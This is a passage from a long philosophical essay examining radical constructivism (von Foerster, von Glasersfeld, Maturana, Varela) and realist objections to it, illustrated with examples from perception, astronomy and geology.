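A small change to the arithmetic illustrates what that underlying reality might contribute, though von Foerster did not use this variant. Let the operation be Op(x) = x/2 + e, where the surroundings determine e. The stable value is now 2e, because halving 2e and adding e gives 2e again. If e is 1, the loop settles at 2, as before. If e then changes to 3, the loop moves from 2 through 4, 5 and 5.5 towards 6. If e is 0, every starting point leads to 0.

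This loop meets all of von Foerster's requirements. It computes each value from the one before and, whatever its starting value, settles on a value that reproduces itself. Yet the settled value depends on e, which comes from outside the loop, and somebody who knew the operation could calculate e from that value. The settled value also depends on the organism's own constitution. A loop that kept a third of the previous value would settle at one and a half times e.

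Von Foerster described a case like this in a 1970 paper, where he imagined an animal in a Y-shaped maze. A left turn brings a shock and a right turn brings food. The animal has eight internal states. It turns left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. A shock moves it to the next state, with state 1 following state 8, and food leaves its state unchanged. An animal that starts in state 1 gets four shocks, reaches state 5, and turns right forever. He wanted to show that training had made the animal trivial. But if the experimenter swaps the food and the shock, the same animal ends up turning left forever, so its eigenbehaviour depends on where the food is.

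The human grip is a good example of an eigenbehaviour. In 1984 the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift small objects covered in sandpaper, suede or silk between finger and thumb. People gripped the slippery silk harder than the sandpaper, and kept the force just above the minimum needed to stop the object from sliding, so the force was also a fairly good measure of friction. When an anaesthetic numbed their fingertips, they adjusted their grip much less well.

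Agreement between people has the same two sources. Von Foerster held that objects become "objective" when one observer supposes there is another like herself and their eigenbehaviours come to sustain each other. *Thinking in Eigenbehaviors as a Transdisciplinary Approach* likewise suggests that "reality" could be a set of eigenforms that arise from interaction. Kauffman adds that there is no solipsism as long as people share their operations. But two people who share the operation x/2 + e will settle at 2 and 6 if e is 1 for one of them and 3 for the other, so they must also share e to agree.

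### Who can name e?

A constructivist will answer that only someone outside the loop can name e. The woman with the ball has a succession of sensations and nothing to compare them with. Fields and colleagues make the same point about two agents exchanging signals, where only a theorist who observes both can tell that there are two. The theorist also has her own loop, so the e she names is one of her own stable values.

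A loop that halves its previous value and adds e settles at 2 if e is 1. The settled value moves to 4 if e rises to 2, or if e stays at 1 and the loop starts keeping three-quarters of the previous value. So the organism can't tell from the settled value alone whether its surroundings have changed or it has. In the same way, a room may feel cold to someone because it is cold or because they have a fever.

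An organism can also learn from the values its loop passes through as it settles. Suppose a jolt pushes both loops from 4 up to 8. The halving loop comes back through 6 and 5, and the other through 7 and 6.25. If a person remembers 8, 6 and 5, and supposes that each step keeps a proportion *a* of the last value and adds a fixed amount e, she has two equations, 6 = 8*a* + e and 5 = 6*a* + e. Their only solution is *a* = ½ and e = 2. She has worked out e from her own values, without observing the loop from outside.

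She has still assumed a simple kind of loop, and she doesn't know what e is. It might be warmth, weight, or something her own body adds each time, like the 1 in von Foerster's original example. She can test this last possibility by picking up a different ball. If the added amount changes whenever she swaps balls, and returns to its old value when she goes back to the first one, her body alone is an unlikely source. This method seems to fit von Foerster's insistence that we learn by acting.

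*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) handles the outside view more simply, by treating the state of a robot and the state of the pendulum it controls as one point in a combined space. The closed loop includes both, so nobody could work out where it settles from the robot's half alone. Von Foerster had taken the same step in 1970, when he coupled an organism to its environment and called the pair closed. In 1993 he noted that changing an outside parameter can push a system into quite different eigenbehaviours.

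At a symposium in the early 1980s, the neuroscientist Karl Pribram told von Foerster that he liked the whole framework but had one problem with it. He asked why something surprising happened when he went into the laboratory knowing how things were supposed to go. Von Foerster replied, "you even invent your surprises", and explained that Pribram could be surprised because he had stopped being preoccupied with explanations. That may explain how Pribram came to notice the result, but not why he got that result instead of the one he expected.

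## What separates good knowledge from bad if it does not copy reality?

Pribram's experiment contradicted his expectation, and a realist would say that the expectation was false. Someone who accepts the limit claim cannot call it false in the sense that it failed to match an independent world. But constructivists still think some ideas are better than others, so they need another standard. Von Glasersfeld, Maturana and Varela did not quite agree on what it should be.

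### The key and the lock

Von Glasersfeld judged actions, concepts and theories by their viability. They are viable as long as they help a person do what she has set out to do. Suppose a boy has worked out his own rule for subtraction, taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 58 − 17 he gets 41, which is right. His rule is viable until he tries 52 − 17, gets 45, then takes 17 sweets from a pile of 52 and finds that only 35 are left.

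Von Glasersfeld used the paint on the wall, mentioned earlier, as his example of a match. His example of a fit was a key, which fits if it opens the lock and need not resemble anything. Burglars open doors with tools shaped quite unlike the owner's key. Von Glasersfeld wrote that all of us, from scientists to animals, face our surroundings as a burglar faces a lock. He added that the fit "describes a capacity of the key, not of the lock".

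Von Glasersfeld compared knowledge to evolution. He read Darwin as saying that natural selection removes organisms that cannot live in their surroundings and leaves the others alone, so a species either fits or dies out, and there are no degrees of fit. Biologists would object that a moth that leaves eleven surviving offspring where its neighbours leave ten is fitter than they are, although they all survive, and over many generations its descendants can replace theirs. Von Glasersfeld's own account of ideas also relies on degrees of fit, since he held that people drop a way of doing things when it fails too often and they can build a more reliable one.

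Von Glasersfeld acknowledged his debts to Giambattista Vico and Immanuel Kant. Vico, a Neapolitan philosopher, argued in 1710 that to know a thing is to have made it, so God knows the world and human beings know only what they have put together themselves. Kant argued later in the century that space and time belong to our way of experiencing things. If so, an apple's being a separate object may be our contribution, as well as its colour and taste. Von Glasersfeld accepted this but thought Kant had made the mind's contribution too rigid. He preferred Vico's view that the limits we meet come from what we have already built.

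In Piaget's account of how knowledge is built, children learn in their first two years to treat some of their experiences as repeated encounters with one lasting object. Adults still have to make this judgement, and magicians exploit it. A magician borrows a spectator's ring, throws another ring across the room to his assistant, and lets the spectator find the borrowed ring in his own coat pocket. The audience takes the two rings for one. Von Glasersfeld inferred that an object's continuity is always the observer's work and never a given fact. The observer does make the judgement, but the trick works because there are two rings, and the magician has to know this to perform it.

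According to Riegler's *What Does the Future Hold for Radical Constructivism?*, two principles define von Glasersfeld's position. The first is that knowers actively build up their knowledge, and the second is that cognition serves to organise experience, not to discover reality. "Trivial" constructivism accepts only the first. In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, von Glasersfeld (1991) wrote that it appears in professionals who treat other people's knowledge as a subjective construction but never doubt the objectivity of their own.

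His advice to teachers, to treat whatever a pupil produces as something that makes sense to the pupil, was good. A teacher who asks the boy how he got 45 will discover his rule and can then choose a sum that breaks it. But she can do this while thinking that 35 is simply the right answer. She can also doubt her own ideas as readily as the boy's and still suppose that some of them are true.

### Who judges what works

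Maturana's standard was effective action in a domain. Von Glasersfeld thought this was equivalent to viability, and that both resembled the American pragmatists' slogan, "True is what works". He preferred Maturana's version because in it effectiveness is always judged within a domain that some observer has marked out, so nobody can conclude that an effective action has made contact with a world beyond all domains.

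Von Glasersfeld and Maturana differed over who judges whether knowledge is good. Von Glasersfeld gave that role to the person whose goal is at stake, while Maturana gave it to whoever accepts the action as adequate, as when a teacher passes or fails the student with the altimeter. In his introduction to *The Origins of the Biology of Cognition* (Maturana and Poerksen, 2011), Maturana extended this to science, arguing that a scientist who asks a question about nature decides what will count as a valid answer by choosing a criterion.

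Maturana thought that a mistake does not occur in the present. A person who makes one does not know it at the time; if she did, she would be lying. On his view, the mistake arises later, when she compares what she did with something else that she now accepts. Suppose a pharmacist hands over the wrong tablets and realises it that evening. Maturana was right that she acted honestly, and he had a humane point in asking why we punish people for mistakes. But she will telephone the patient at once, because the tablets were already wrong and dangerous when she handed them over. The mistake therefore happened before she recognised it.

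It is doubtful whether Maturana accepted the label "constructivist". The family therapist Karl Tomm, whom Proulx cites, reported in 1989 that Maturana's position differed from constructivism. In conversation with the journalist Bernhard Poerksen, Maturana suggested the label "super-realist" instead, meaning someone who believes in countless equally valid realities. In his introduction he called his theory a new metaphysics, in which the world we live in arises with what we do.

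Maturana and von Glasersfeld disagreed about substance as well as wording. Von Glasersfeld insisted that his theory was about knowing, not being, whereas Maturana sometimes said that nothing exists until somebody distinguishes it. Oddly, an article abstract reproduced in *Radical Constructivism* (2010) places von Glasersfeld at the last viable position before solipsism and calls Maturana a "radical realist". This makes some sense given where each man began. Von Glasersfeld started from a single person's stream of experience, while Maturana started from many living systems and an account of how they come to share a language. Blanco (2005), in *El Constructivismo Biológico*, suspects that both still retain the metaphysics they were trying to avoid.

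### Varela's middle way

Varela's views were once close to von Glasersfeld's. In a joint talk given in 1977 and published as *Problems of Knowledge and Cognizing Organisms* (1987), they held that knowledge is valid as long as experience does not overturn it, and that infinitely many other laws might serve just as well as the ones we have.

By 1991, Varela wanted a different account. *The Embodied Mind*, which he published that year with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, rejects both the view that cognition recovers a ready-made outer world and the opposite view that it projects an inner one. The book compares the two positions to the chicken and the egg, and proposes that organism and world specify each other through a long history of action, a process it calls enaction. In von Glasersfeld's picture, people try one key after another in a lock that stays the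 same, whereas on the enactive view generations of keys have also worn the lock into shape.

Colour was their main example. Bees see ultraviolet light, and many flowers have ultraviolet patterns that guide bees to the nectar. Varela, Thompson and Rosch suggested that the bees' eyes and the flowers' colours had evolved together, so that neither came first. In 1996 the biologist Lars Chittka compared bees with other insects and with crustaceans, and concluded that the ancestors of bees had receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green long before there were flowers. If he is right, the flowers adapted to the bees' eyes much more than the eyes adapted to the flowers. That still fits half of the enactive idea, because animals helped to shape the coloured world that bees now live in. But it also shows that biologists can test case by case whether animals and their world specify each other, and that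 the influence may go mostly in one direction.

Proulx thinks this idea of bringing forth a world separates Maturana and Varela from constructivists, and suggests calling them "bring forthists". The idea works best for things that living creatures can change, such as the soil that earthworms make and live in, or the ponds that beavers make. It is much harder to see how astronomers have specified the orbit of Mercury.

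### The man in the bowler hat

All these positions face the charge of solipsism. If a person's world consists of what she has built from her own experience, other people seem to be among the things she has built. Von Glasersfeld and Varela accepted something close to this. They wrote that there is no logical justification for treating other people as independently real, since each of us picks them out within experience just as we pick out frogs and shadows.

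At the end of *On Constructing a Reality*, von Foerster admitted that he had been describing solipsism, but said that he had been describing only one organism and argued that things change when there are two. He imagined a gentleman in a bowler hat who insists that he alone is real and that everything else exists in his imagination. The gentleman cannot deny that this imaginary universe contains figures much like himself. He must concede that they too may insist that they alone are real, and that he may then be a figure in their imagination.

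Von Foerster appealed to what he called the principle of relativity, which rejects any hypothesis that holds for each of two cases separately but not for both together. The inhabitants of Earth and of Venus can each consistently claim to live at the centre of the universe, but the claims fail when they meet. In the same way, the solipsist's claim fails when he invents a second autonomous being. Von Foerster admitted that the principle is not a logical necessity and that nobody can prove it true or false. "I am free to choose either to adopt this principle or to reject it", he said. If he rejects it, he is the centre of the universe and his language is a monologue. If he adopts it, neither he nor the other person is the centre, and the relation between them takes that place. He summed this up as "Reality = Community".

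The admission is to his credit, but the argument is weaker than it suggests, even for somebody who likes the principle. If a figure in a dream tells the dreamer "you are only in my dream", the dreamer has no rival, because nobody is making the claim. The two claims compete only if there really are two people, which the gentleman denies. Even if there are two, the conflict doesn't refute both claims. Two people who each say they hold the only winning lottery ticket can't both be right, but one of them may be.

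The story is persuasive for a different reason. The gentleman has no better grounds for his claim than anyone else has. Other people flinch, complain of toothache and argue, much as he does, so it would be strange if he were the only one with a mind. This is a good reason, though not a proof, to believe that other people exist whether or not he imagines them. A person who has a good reason to believe something is not free to reject it as a matter of taste.

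The comparison with the planets also works against the conclusion. Earthlings and Venusians are both wrong because both planets go round the Sun, and did so before anyone could agree on it. Communities can agree on something false, as doctors did in von Foerster's own city, Vienna. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the staff of a maternity clinic there wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and deaths among the mothers fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Most of his colleagues rejected his explanation, and for decades doctors elsewhere continued to cause deaths by not washing their hands.

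Von Foerster may have meant something milder, that we come to call things real in dealing with one another. Von Glasersfeld described how that might happen. Suppose you have arranged to meet a friend, snow falls overnight, and you believe the longer road is now quicker. You predict that he will take it. If he does, and tells you the snow was the reason, your belief about the roads will seem much more solid. Von Glasersfeld concluded that knowledge, and not only ethics, requires taking other people into account.

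This describes well why we check our ideas with other people. But the friend's report is worth having because he made up his own mind and could have come by the short road. Wittgenstein made fun of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. If the friend were only one of my constructions, his agreement would be no more evidence than a second copy of the paper.

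### More choices

Von Foerster also concluded that autonomy implies responsibility, because if I alone decide how I act, then I am responsible for what I do. He added an ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices."

The step from autonomy to responsibility depends on an ambiguity in the word "autonomous". In von Foerster's sense, every living organism is autonomous, including bacteria and cats, but nobody holds a cat responsible for killing a bird. People are responsible for what they do because they can foresee the consequences, understand that others will suffer from them, and treat that as a reason to stop. These abilities may require von Foerster's doughnut-shaped nervous system, but such a nervous system is not enough, since cats have one too.

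Taken strictly, Maturana's biology could even provide an excuse for harming people. A poisoner might argue that he only triggered a change, and that the victim's own structure determined her death. A court would reject this defence because he knew that cyanide kills people. Maturana himself tied responsibility to awareness of the consequences of our actions, which seems right. But a person can be aware of consequences only if beliefs about them can be right or wrong.

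In his 1991 lecture in Paris, von Foerster gave a better argument that doesn't rely on neurophysiology. Some questions are decidable, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, because the rules of arithmetic settle the answer. Others are undecidable in principle, and he said that only these are left for us to decide. Since nothing compels our answer, we are free to choose it and responsible for what we choose. People avoid this responsibility by hiding in hierarchies ("I was told to do it"), by claiming they had no choice, or by appealing to objectivity, which reduces the observer to a copying machine.

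This describes very well how officials talk. But von Foerster's own example of an undecidable question was the origin of the universe, which he considered undecidable because nobody was there to watch. Nobody watched the Permian lightning either, and a lack of witnesses doesn't make a question undecidable. Astronomers have strong evidence that the universe was once hot and dense, including the faint microwave radiation that reaches us from every direction, and anyone who prefers a universe without a beginning has to explain that radiation. Whether to have children or forgive a brother is a much better example, because evidence can inform these decisions but can't settle them.

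The imperative is appealing, and it suits family therapists, whose clients often believe that they have only one way to behave. As a general rule, however, it does not specify whose choices matter. The abolition of slavery took a choice away from slave owners and gave many to the people they had owned. To apply the imperative here, one must already know that the freedom of the enslaved matters more than the owners' power. More choices are also not always better, since a man trying to stop drinking may sensibly ask his wife to lock the cupboard. Von Foerster said in Paris that "Thou shalt" belongs to moral codes, while ethics is limited to "I shall", and on that view his imperative is best taken as advice to himself.

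Von Glasersfeld (2001) extended responsibility to scientists, arguing in *The Radical Constructivist View of Science* that if theories are our constructions, nobody can blame the world for them, and scientists might stop believing that their research should be free of ethical restrictions. Scientists are certainly responsible for which questions they pursue and what they do with the answers, but they are not responsible in the same way for the answers themselves. *From Being to Doing*, a review of Maturana and Poerksen's book, warns that under one interpretation of such ideas, scientists would edit their findings according to the political and social outcomes, though the reviewer is sure that neither Maturana nor von Foerster intended this.

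### When the key does not turn

Riegler argues that we build our world but cannot build it at will, because our experiences depend on one another, much as a driver can reach only the places that the roads connect. This answers a common objection to constructivism, that if we build our world, we should be able to walk through a closed door. The idea of a door and the experience of bumping into it have grown together over a long time, which makes them very hard to change.

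This may explain why people find it hard to change old habits of thought, but it does not explain what happens when someone walks into a spotless glass door. The knowledge she had built up led her to believe that the way was open, and her ideas were consistent with one another until she hit the glass.

Von Glasersfeld had a stronger answer. He held that the real world enters our experience only through its constraints. We meet it only "where our constructions break down", and even then we get no picture of it, because we can describe the failure only in the concepts we used to build what failed. He compared us to a bricklayer who builds only with bricks and so must put an arch over every door and window. The bricklayer is mistaken if he thinks he has discovered a law of the world.

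The bricklayer is mistaken if he thinks all openings need arches, since a steel beam would do. But he has discovered that a row of bricks will not hang in the air, which he did not choose, even though he chose to build with bricks.

A key's fit also reveals more about the lock than von Glasersfeld's comparison suggests. A locksmith without a key can insert a blank one and try to turn it. It won't turn, but the pins press against it and leave tiny marks. He files the metal where the marks are and tries again, repeating this until the lock opens. Each failed attempt gives him information about the position of the pins. The finished key may have a different handle or metal from the owner's, but it has to match that key closely wherever a pin rests.

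### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Any two bodies attract each other with a force that is proportional to the product of their masses and falls off with the square of the distance between them. The law was viable, but by the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers calculated for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where that planet should be. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope in Berlin at that part of the sky and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

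Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's law. The orbit is an ellipse whose long axis slowly turns, and it turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than the law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier, who put the excess at 38 arcseconds in 1859, tried the same solution again and proposed that another unknown planet, later called Vulcan, was circling close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it.

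Le Verrier's two searches ended differently because there was a planet beyond Uranus but none of the required kind inside Mercury's orbit. He used the same law of gravitation and much the same mathematics both times, so if the limits on our ideas came only from what we have already built, the searches should have ended alike.

Von Glasersfeld's point about concepts is partly right here. Astronomers could express the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as 43 arcseconds a century only after subtracting the much larger effect of the other planets, which they calculated from Newton's law. But the number was far more useful than a bare report that the law had failed, because any replacement had to produce it for Mercury while still predicting the other planets' orbits correctly. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity fell off with distance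 to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. His law fitted Mercury as well as any other proposal. But it would also have turned the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and within ten years better calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, gives the extra turn in each orbit as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − ε²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and ε a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For the Earth the same formula gives less than 4 arcseconds a century.

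Von Glasersfeld counted the change from Newton to Einstein among the upheavals in science. He thought it an illusion that a theory that keeps succeeding must somehow reflect the structure of an independent reality. The change supports his view in part, because it shows that lasting success does not guarantee that everything a theory mentions is real. Astronomers relied for over two hundred years on Newton's force, which acts instantly across empty space, but Einstein's theory has no such force, so it probably does not exist.

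But calling Newton's law viable only repeats that it worked, without explaining why. Einstein's theory explains its success, because where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly compared with light, Einstein's equations give almost exactly Newton's results. Newton had the relations between masses, distances and motions nearly right, though he was wrong about what produced them.

Von Glasersfeld and Varela were also right that infinitely many other laws would work as well. A law of gravity with an exponent that differed from 2 only in the thirtieth decimal place would pass every test anybody could carry out. However, all the laws that pass give nearly the same position for Neptune tonight, so we can still know where it will be.

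To illustrate the constructivist view of science, von Glasersfeld quoted Einstein's comparison of a scientist with a man trying to understand a watch he cannot open. The man sees the hands move and hears the ticking. He may imagine a mechanism that accounts for everything he observes, but he can never be sure it is the only one. He could not tell, for example, whether the watch contains a spring or a battery. But by counting, he can find that the minute hand goes round twelve times for each turn of the hour hand, and whatever is inside the case has to produce that ratio.

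## Does it follow that we cannot know an independent world?

By counting the turns of the hands, the man with the closed watch learned something about its works. On an argument that Maturana gave in 1970, he learned nothing of the kind, because the twelve-to-one ratio is only a relation within his own observations. The argument comes near the end of "Biology of Cognition" and is Maturana's most direct case for the limit claim. Together with the earlier conclusions that Maturana drew on, it has seven steps:

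1. A living system can enter only the interactions that its organisation allows, and its cognition consists in what it does within them.
2. Language does not take a speaker outside this domain. Words orient a listener within the listener's own domain, and do not pass on information about an independent universe.
3. To say something about a thing is to describe it, and we remain among descriptions even when we talk about the universe or about our knowledge of it.
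4. A description is a kind of conduct, and it represents only relations given in interactions.
5. So we can say nothing about what is independent of us and with which we cannot interact.
6. Interactions need something in which to occur, a "substratum". We can assert this need, but we cannot characterise the substratum by properties independent of the observer.
7. So a reality made up of independent entities that we can talk about is a fiction of the domain of descriptions.

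Maturana concluded that "there is no object of knowledge", and that to know is to be able to operate adequately in a situation, alone or with others. He recommended silence about the substratum, citing Wittgenstein. He denied that his view was solipsism or idealism, though he credited Berkeley with already pointing out that we live in a domain of descriptions.

Maturana said a good deal about what he held cannot be said, as Bertrand Russell once remarked of Wittgenstein. In the same report he explained that the predictions implicit in an organism, such as the bacterium's reliance on more glucose, succeed only if the environment does not change in the respect predicted. That is a claim about the surroundings, and it was true of bacteria long before anyone could describe them. Maturana could answer that by "environment" he meant only what an observer describes, but then a bacterium's survival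 would depend on somebody's description, which he surely did not believe.

The argument also drops a condition between steps 5 and 7. Step 5 is about things that are both independent of us and beyond our reach, such as events in a region of space from which no influence can ever arrive. Few realists would object to it, since nobody claims to know about such things. Step 7 is about everything independent of us, including things we interact with constantly. The Moon would be there without us, but astronomers can fire laser pulses at reflectors on it, such as the one the Apollo 11 astronauts left in 1969. By timing the return, which takes about two and a half seconds, they have found that the Moon is moving away by 3.8 centimetres a year. The delay is a relation given in an interaction, as step 4 requires, and it is how they know the distance.

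Maturana defined relations as "interactions through the observer", so for him even the distance between the Earth and the Moon belongs to the observer's domain. But a definition of "relation" cannot settle whether the Moon would keep receding if nobody measured the distance.

### From "constructed" to "unknowable"

Realists have mostly attacked the step from the process claim to the limit claim. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle read Maturana as arguing that we have access only to what living systems construct in their consensual domains, and that therefore no reality exists apart from living systems. Searle replied that human brains produce our knowledge of reality, but it does not follow that they produce the reality we know about. He called the inference a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by how it came about.

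Searle made the same objection to the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who built on Maturana's ideas. Winograd pointed out that "there is water in the refrigerator" can be true for one purpose and false for another. It is false for a thirsty person if the only water is in the cells of an aubergine. Searle agreed that our interests affect what such a sentence claims, but denied that they affect what is in the refrigerator.

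Searle's reading fits what Maturana wrote in 1978 and 1988, that an entity nobody distinguishes does not exist. It fits Maturana's 1970 argument badly, because there he insisted on a substratum. Searle's own realism is also very thin, holding only that things are some way or other and that this does not logically depend on how anybody represents them. It would be consistent with the discovery that Mount Everest does not exist, or that there are no material objects at all, and Searle allowed that it is even consistent with nobody ever being able to get a view of reality. In 1970 Maturana could almost have agreed to it. Searle did believe that we know a great deal about the world, but he listed that as a separate presupposition, and his answer to Maturana does not support it.

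Gadenne, whose examples come mainly from von Glasersfeld and other German-language and social constructivists, addresses the limit claim itself in *The Construction of Realism*. He points out that a mental state can present an object exactly as it is even when a long and complicated causal chain connects the two. The result of a football match may pass through a reporter, a telephone, a newsroom and a radio transmitter before it reaches a listener. None of these stages resembles a goal, and somebody or something has to reconstruct the message at each one, but the listener can still end up with the right score.

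The charge of genetic fallacy needs some care, because the origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to doubt it. A man who learns that his clock stopped yesterday should give up the belief he got from it, even if that belief happens to be right. But a working clock also produces its reading through a mechanism, and nobody doubts the reading for that reason. The test is whether the process would have given a different result if the facts had been different. The frog's convexity fibre, which did not respond to the photographed meadow, passes this test at least roughly. So the process claim neither establishes nor refutes the limit claim, and one has to examine the particular process.

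According to Riegler and Quale's *Can Radical Constructivism Become a Mainstream Endeavor?* (2010), the British philosopher Margaret Boden brought the same charge against von Glasersfeld and Piaget. Von Glasersfeld had already answered that traditional philosophers see a fallacy here because they take true knowledge to be a commodity that exists as such. This is not a good answer, since the example of the stopped clock works without that assumption. His better answer was that his claim about the limits of knowledge did not depend on biology. The sceptics' arguments, he wrote, demolish the belief in objective knowledge "without biology or autopoiesis". So even if Maturana's opponents are right about nerve cells, they still have to answer von Glasersfeld's argument.

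### Trees in the park

Maturana's third and fourth steps have an older argument behind them, which Berkeley published in 1710 in section 23 of his *Principles of Human Knowledge*. Berkeley considers the objection that nothing is easier than to imagine trees in a park, or books in a closet, with nobody there to perceive them. He answers that the objector is thinking of the trees himself the whole time, so he has not conceived of trees that exist without anyone thinking of them.

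Gadenne believes that this argument influenced Kant and, through generations of philosophers, the constructivists. He finds the mistake in the phrase "having something in mind". An idea can be in a person's mind as a part of it, the way a pain is, but a tree can be "in mind" only in the sense that someone is thinking of it. If we confuse the two senses, it seems impossible even to think of a tree outside the mind, although a thought in the mind can be about something outside it.

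The same confusion makes steps 3 and 4 look stronger than they are. Every statement is a description, and describing is a human activity, but the thing described need not be one. Maturana tried to do without the idea that descriptions are about things, treating them instead as ways of coordinating conduct. As the case of cyanide showed, that does not explain the difference between a warning label and a deadly recipe.

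The Australian philosopher David Stove, who was criticizing idealists in general, parodied such reasoning with the argument that we can eat oysters only if they meet the physiological and chemical conditions for being eaten, and therefore we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Replacing "eat" with "know" and "oysters" with "things" produces something similar to arguments that many people have found profound.

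Gadenne acknowledges that refuting Berkeley's argument does not show that we can know, or even think of, things outside our minds. He holds that neither side can settle that question by logic alone.

### A world with no structure

Gadenne's evidence for the existence claim is that the world resists us. A person can shrink an imaginary table at will, but not the table in front of her. Constructivists accept this much, since von Glasersfeld himself spoke of constraints. Gadenne then asks what could be resisting us.

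If the independent world had no structure, it could not explain why a person meets a wall in one place and an open doorway a metre to the left, or why she sees green when she looks at an apple and red when she turns to a book. That variety would have to come from her own mind, which is the idealism that constructivists say they reject. Other people find the doorway in the same place, so some mysterious connection between minds would also have to make their inventions agree.

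Differences between languages do not support constructivism. A community with no interest in the difference between meadows and forests might not have separate words for them. But nobody could learn the word "forest", or apply it to a new case, if the world had no features to go by. In Gadenne's view, language influences which features people attend to but does not create them.

A careful constructivist will reply that he never called the world structureless and says only that nobody knows what its structure is. But this position is harder to defend than it looks. If a person has walked into the wall and through the doorway, and something independent of her accounts for the difference, she knows that it is not the same in both places, even if she doesn't know how it differs. She can't be sure at first that the change was not in herself, but she can walk back and try again, and ask somebody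 else to try. She then has a modest piece of knowledge about something she did not make.

### Older than any observer

Searle also thought that if there had never been anybody to represent anything, everything would have gone on just the same, apart from the tiny corner of the world that our representations affect, and that it will go on when we are all dead. Other philosophers have turned this into an argument from the past. Michael Devitt, in *Realism and Truth*, asked how dinosaurs and stars could depend on the activities of our minds. Paul Boghossian, in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), argued that if we had constructed mountains, which were there before us, we would have had to cause something in the past. Devitt and Boghossian were arguing mainly against philosophers such as Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam, but Maturana's remark that an entity has no existence outside the domain of its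 distinction faces the same objection.

The fused sand left by Permian lightning is a young example. Geologists have found crystals of zircon in Western Australia that are about 4.4 billion years old, far older than the oldest undisputed traces of life. Zircon takes in uranium as it forms but almost no lead, so nearly all the lead in a crystal comes from uranium that has decayed since. Half of any quantity of uranium-238 turns into lead-206 in 4.47 billion years. After t billion years, the number of lead-206 atoms for each remaining atom of uranium-238 is therefore

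2^(t/4.47) − 1

If t is 4.4, this comes to about 0.98. The rarer uranium-235 decays into lead-207 with a half-life of only 0.704 billion years, and the same calculation gives about 75 atoms of lead-207 for each remaining atom of uranium-235. The two numbers could hardly be more different, and in a crystal that has kept its lead they give the same age. (Crystals often lose some, and geologists use the mismatch between the two clocks to detect this.)

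Such cases are a bigger problem for some constructivists than for others. Riegler and Quale report Boden's distinction between "ontic" constructivism, which denies that there is an objective reality, and the "cognitive" kind, which she attributes to von Glasersfeld. The zircon counts heavily against the ontic kind, but von Glasersfeld could accept the geologists' whole calculation as a very good way of organising their experience of stones.

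The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux considered replies of this type in *After Finitude* (2006). He said that philosophers who hold that we know only the world as it is given to us will repeat a date such as 4.4 billion years ago but silently add "for us". If the addition means that our evidence supports the date, a realist will agree. If it means that the crystal's formation depends on the people who now think about it, it contradicts the date, because something that depends on people alive today did not happen before them. Von Glasersfeld might reject both meanings and say that he suspends judgement about the crystal itself. He would then need a reason for suspending it even though two clocks agree, and for this he relied on the sceptics.

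### Nobody can look from outside

The sceptical reason is that nobody can compare a description of a thing with the thing as it is apart from any description. Von Glasersfeld wrote that the traditional theory of knowledge relies on a correspondence in form between knowledge and the world which "can never be demonstrated". We can check an idea only against more experience and more ideas. In the 2010 issue, the philosopher David Kenneth Johnson therefore classed radical constructivism as a contemporary form of scepticism.

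The Austrian philosopher Josef Mitterer, who criticises both constructivists and realists, gave an ingenious version of this argument, which Gadenne examines. One person says that a table is plastic, and another says that it is wooden. The first runs her hand over the top, gets a splinter and changes her mind. A realist would say that the table proved her wrong. Mitterer says that she can appeal to the table only by describing it again, this time as wooden, so one description has merely replaced another.

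Gadenne answers that the woman gave up her belief that the table was plastic because of an experience, and accepted that it was wood only afterwards. Mitterer has a point, since a person needs some concepts to take a pain in her hand as a splinter from the tabletop. But when she put her hand down, the only description she accepted was that the table was plastic. Neither that description nor the rival one, which she did not yet believe, produced the splinter.

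We can also test an idea without looking at the undescribed world. Gadenne describes testing as comparing hypotheses to see which one accounts for the observations. He gives the shape of the Earth as an example. During a lunar eclipse, the Earth's shadow always has a round edge. A flat disc would cast a round shadow when it faced the Sun squarely, but an oval or a thin strip when the light hit it at an angle. The round edge therefore counts against the flat disc, and we can see this without comparing a description of the Earth with the Earth itself.

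The demand for direct comparison would also rule out von Glasersfeld's alternative. To judge an idea viable, a person has to know that it has worked. She may remember that this key opened this door yesterday, but she cannot compare that experience with her memory of it, because the experience is over. Gadenne mentions in passing that we can never be certain whether we remember our experiences correctly, or what we will experience next. If we cannot know about tables because we cannot make the comparison, we cannot know which ideas have worked either.

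A constructivist could say there is still a difference, because she once had yesterday's experience, whereas nobody has ever encountered a table apart from experience. That is true, but she does not have yesterday's experience now, when she needs it. She trusts her memory because it agrees with other things, such as the scratch on the lock and what her neighbour says, and a realist defends trusting her eyes in the same way.

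### Right and wrong answers

Other critics worked in education, where von Glasersfeld had most of his followers. One was Robert Nola, a philosopher in Auckland. Peters (1995), in *Constructing objectivism*, set out Nola's case and replied to it. Nola started from the view, which goes back to Plato, that knowledge is true belief held for good reasons. He argued that constructivists who abandon objective knowledge have trouble explaining how a teacher could correct a pupil's false idea. Riegler and Quale quote a later paper in which he complained that radical constructivists no longer have any notion of correct and incorrect answers in science.

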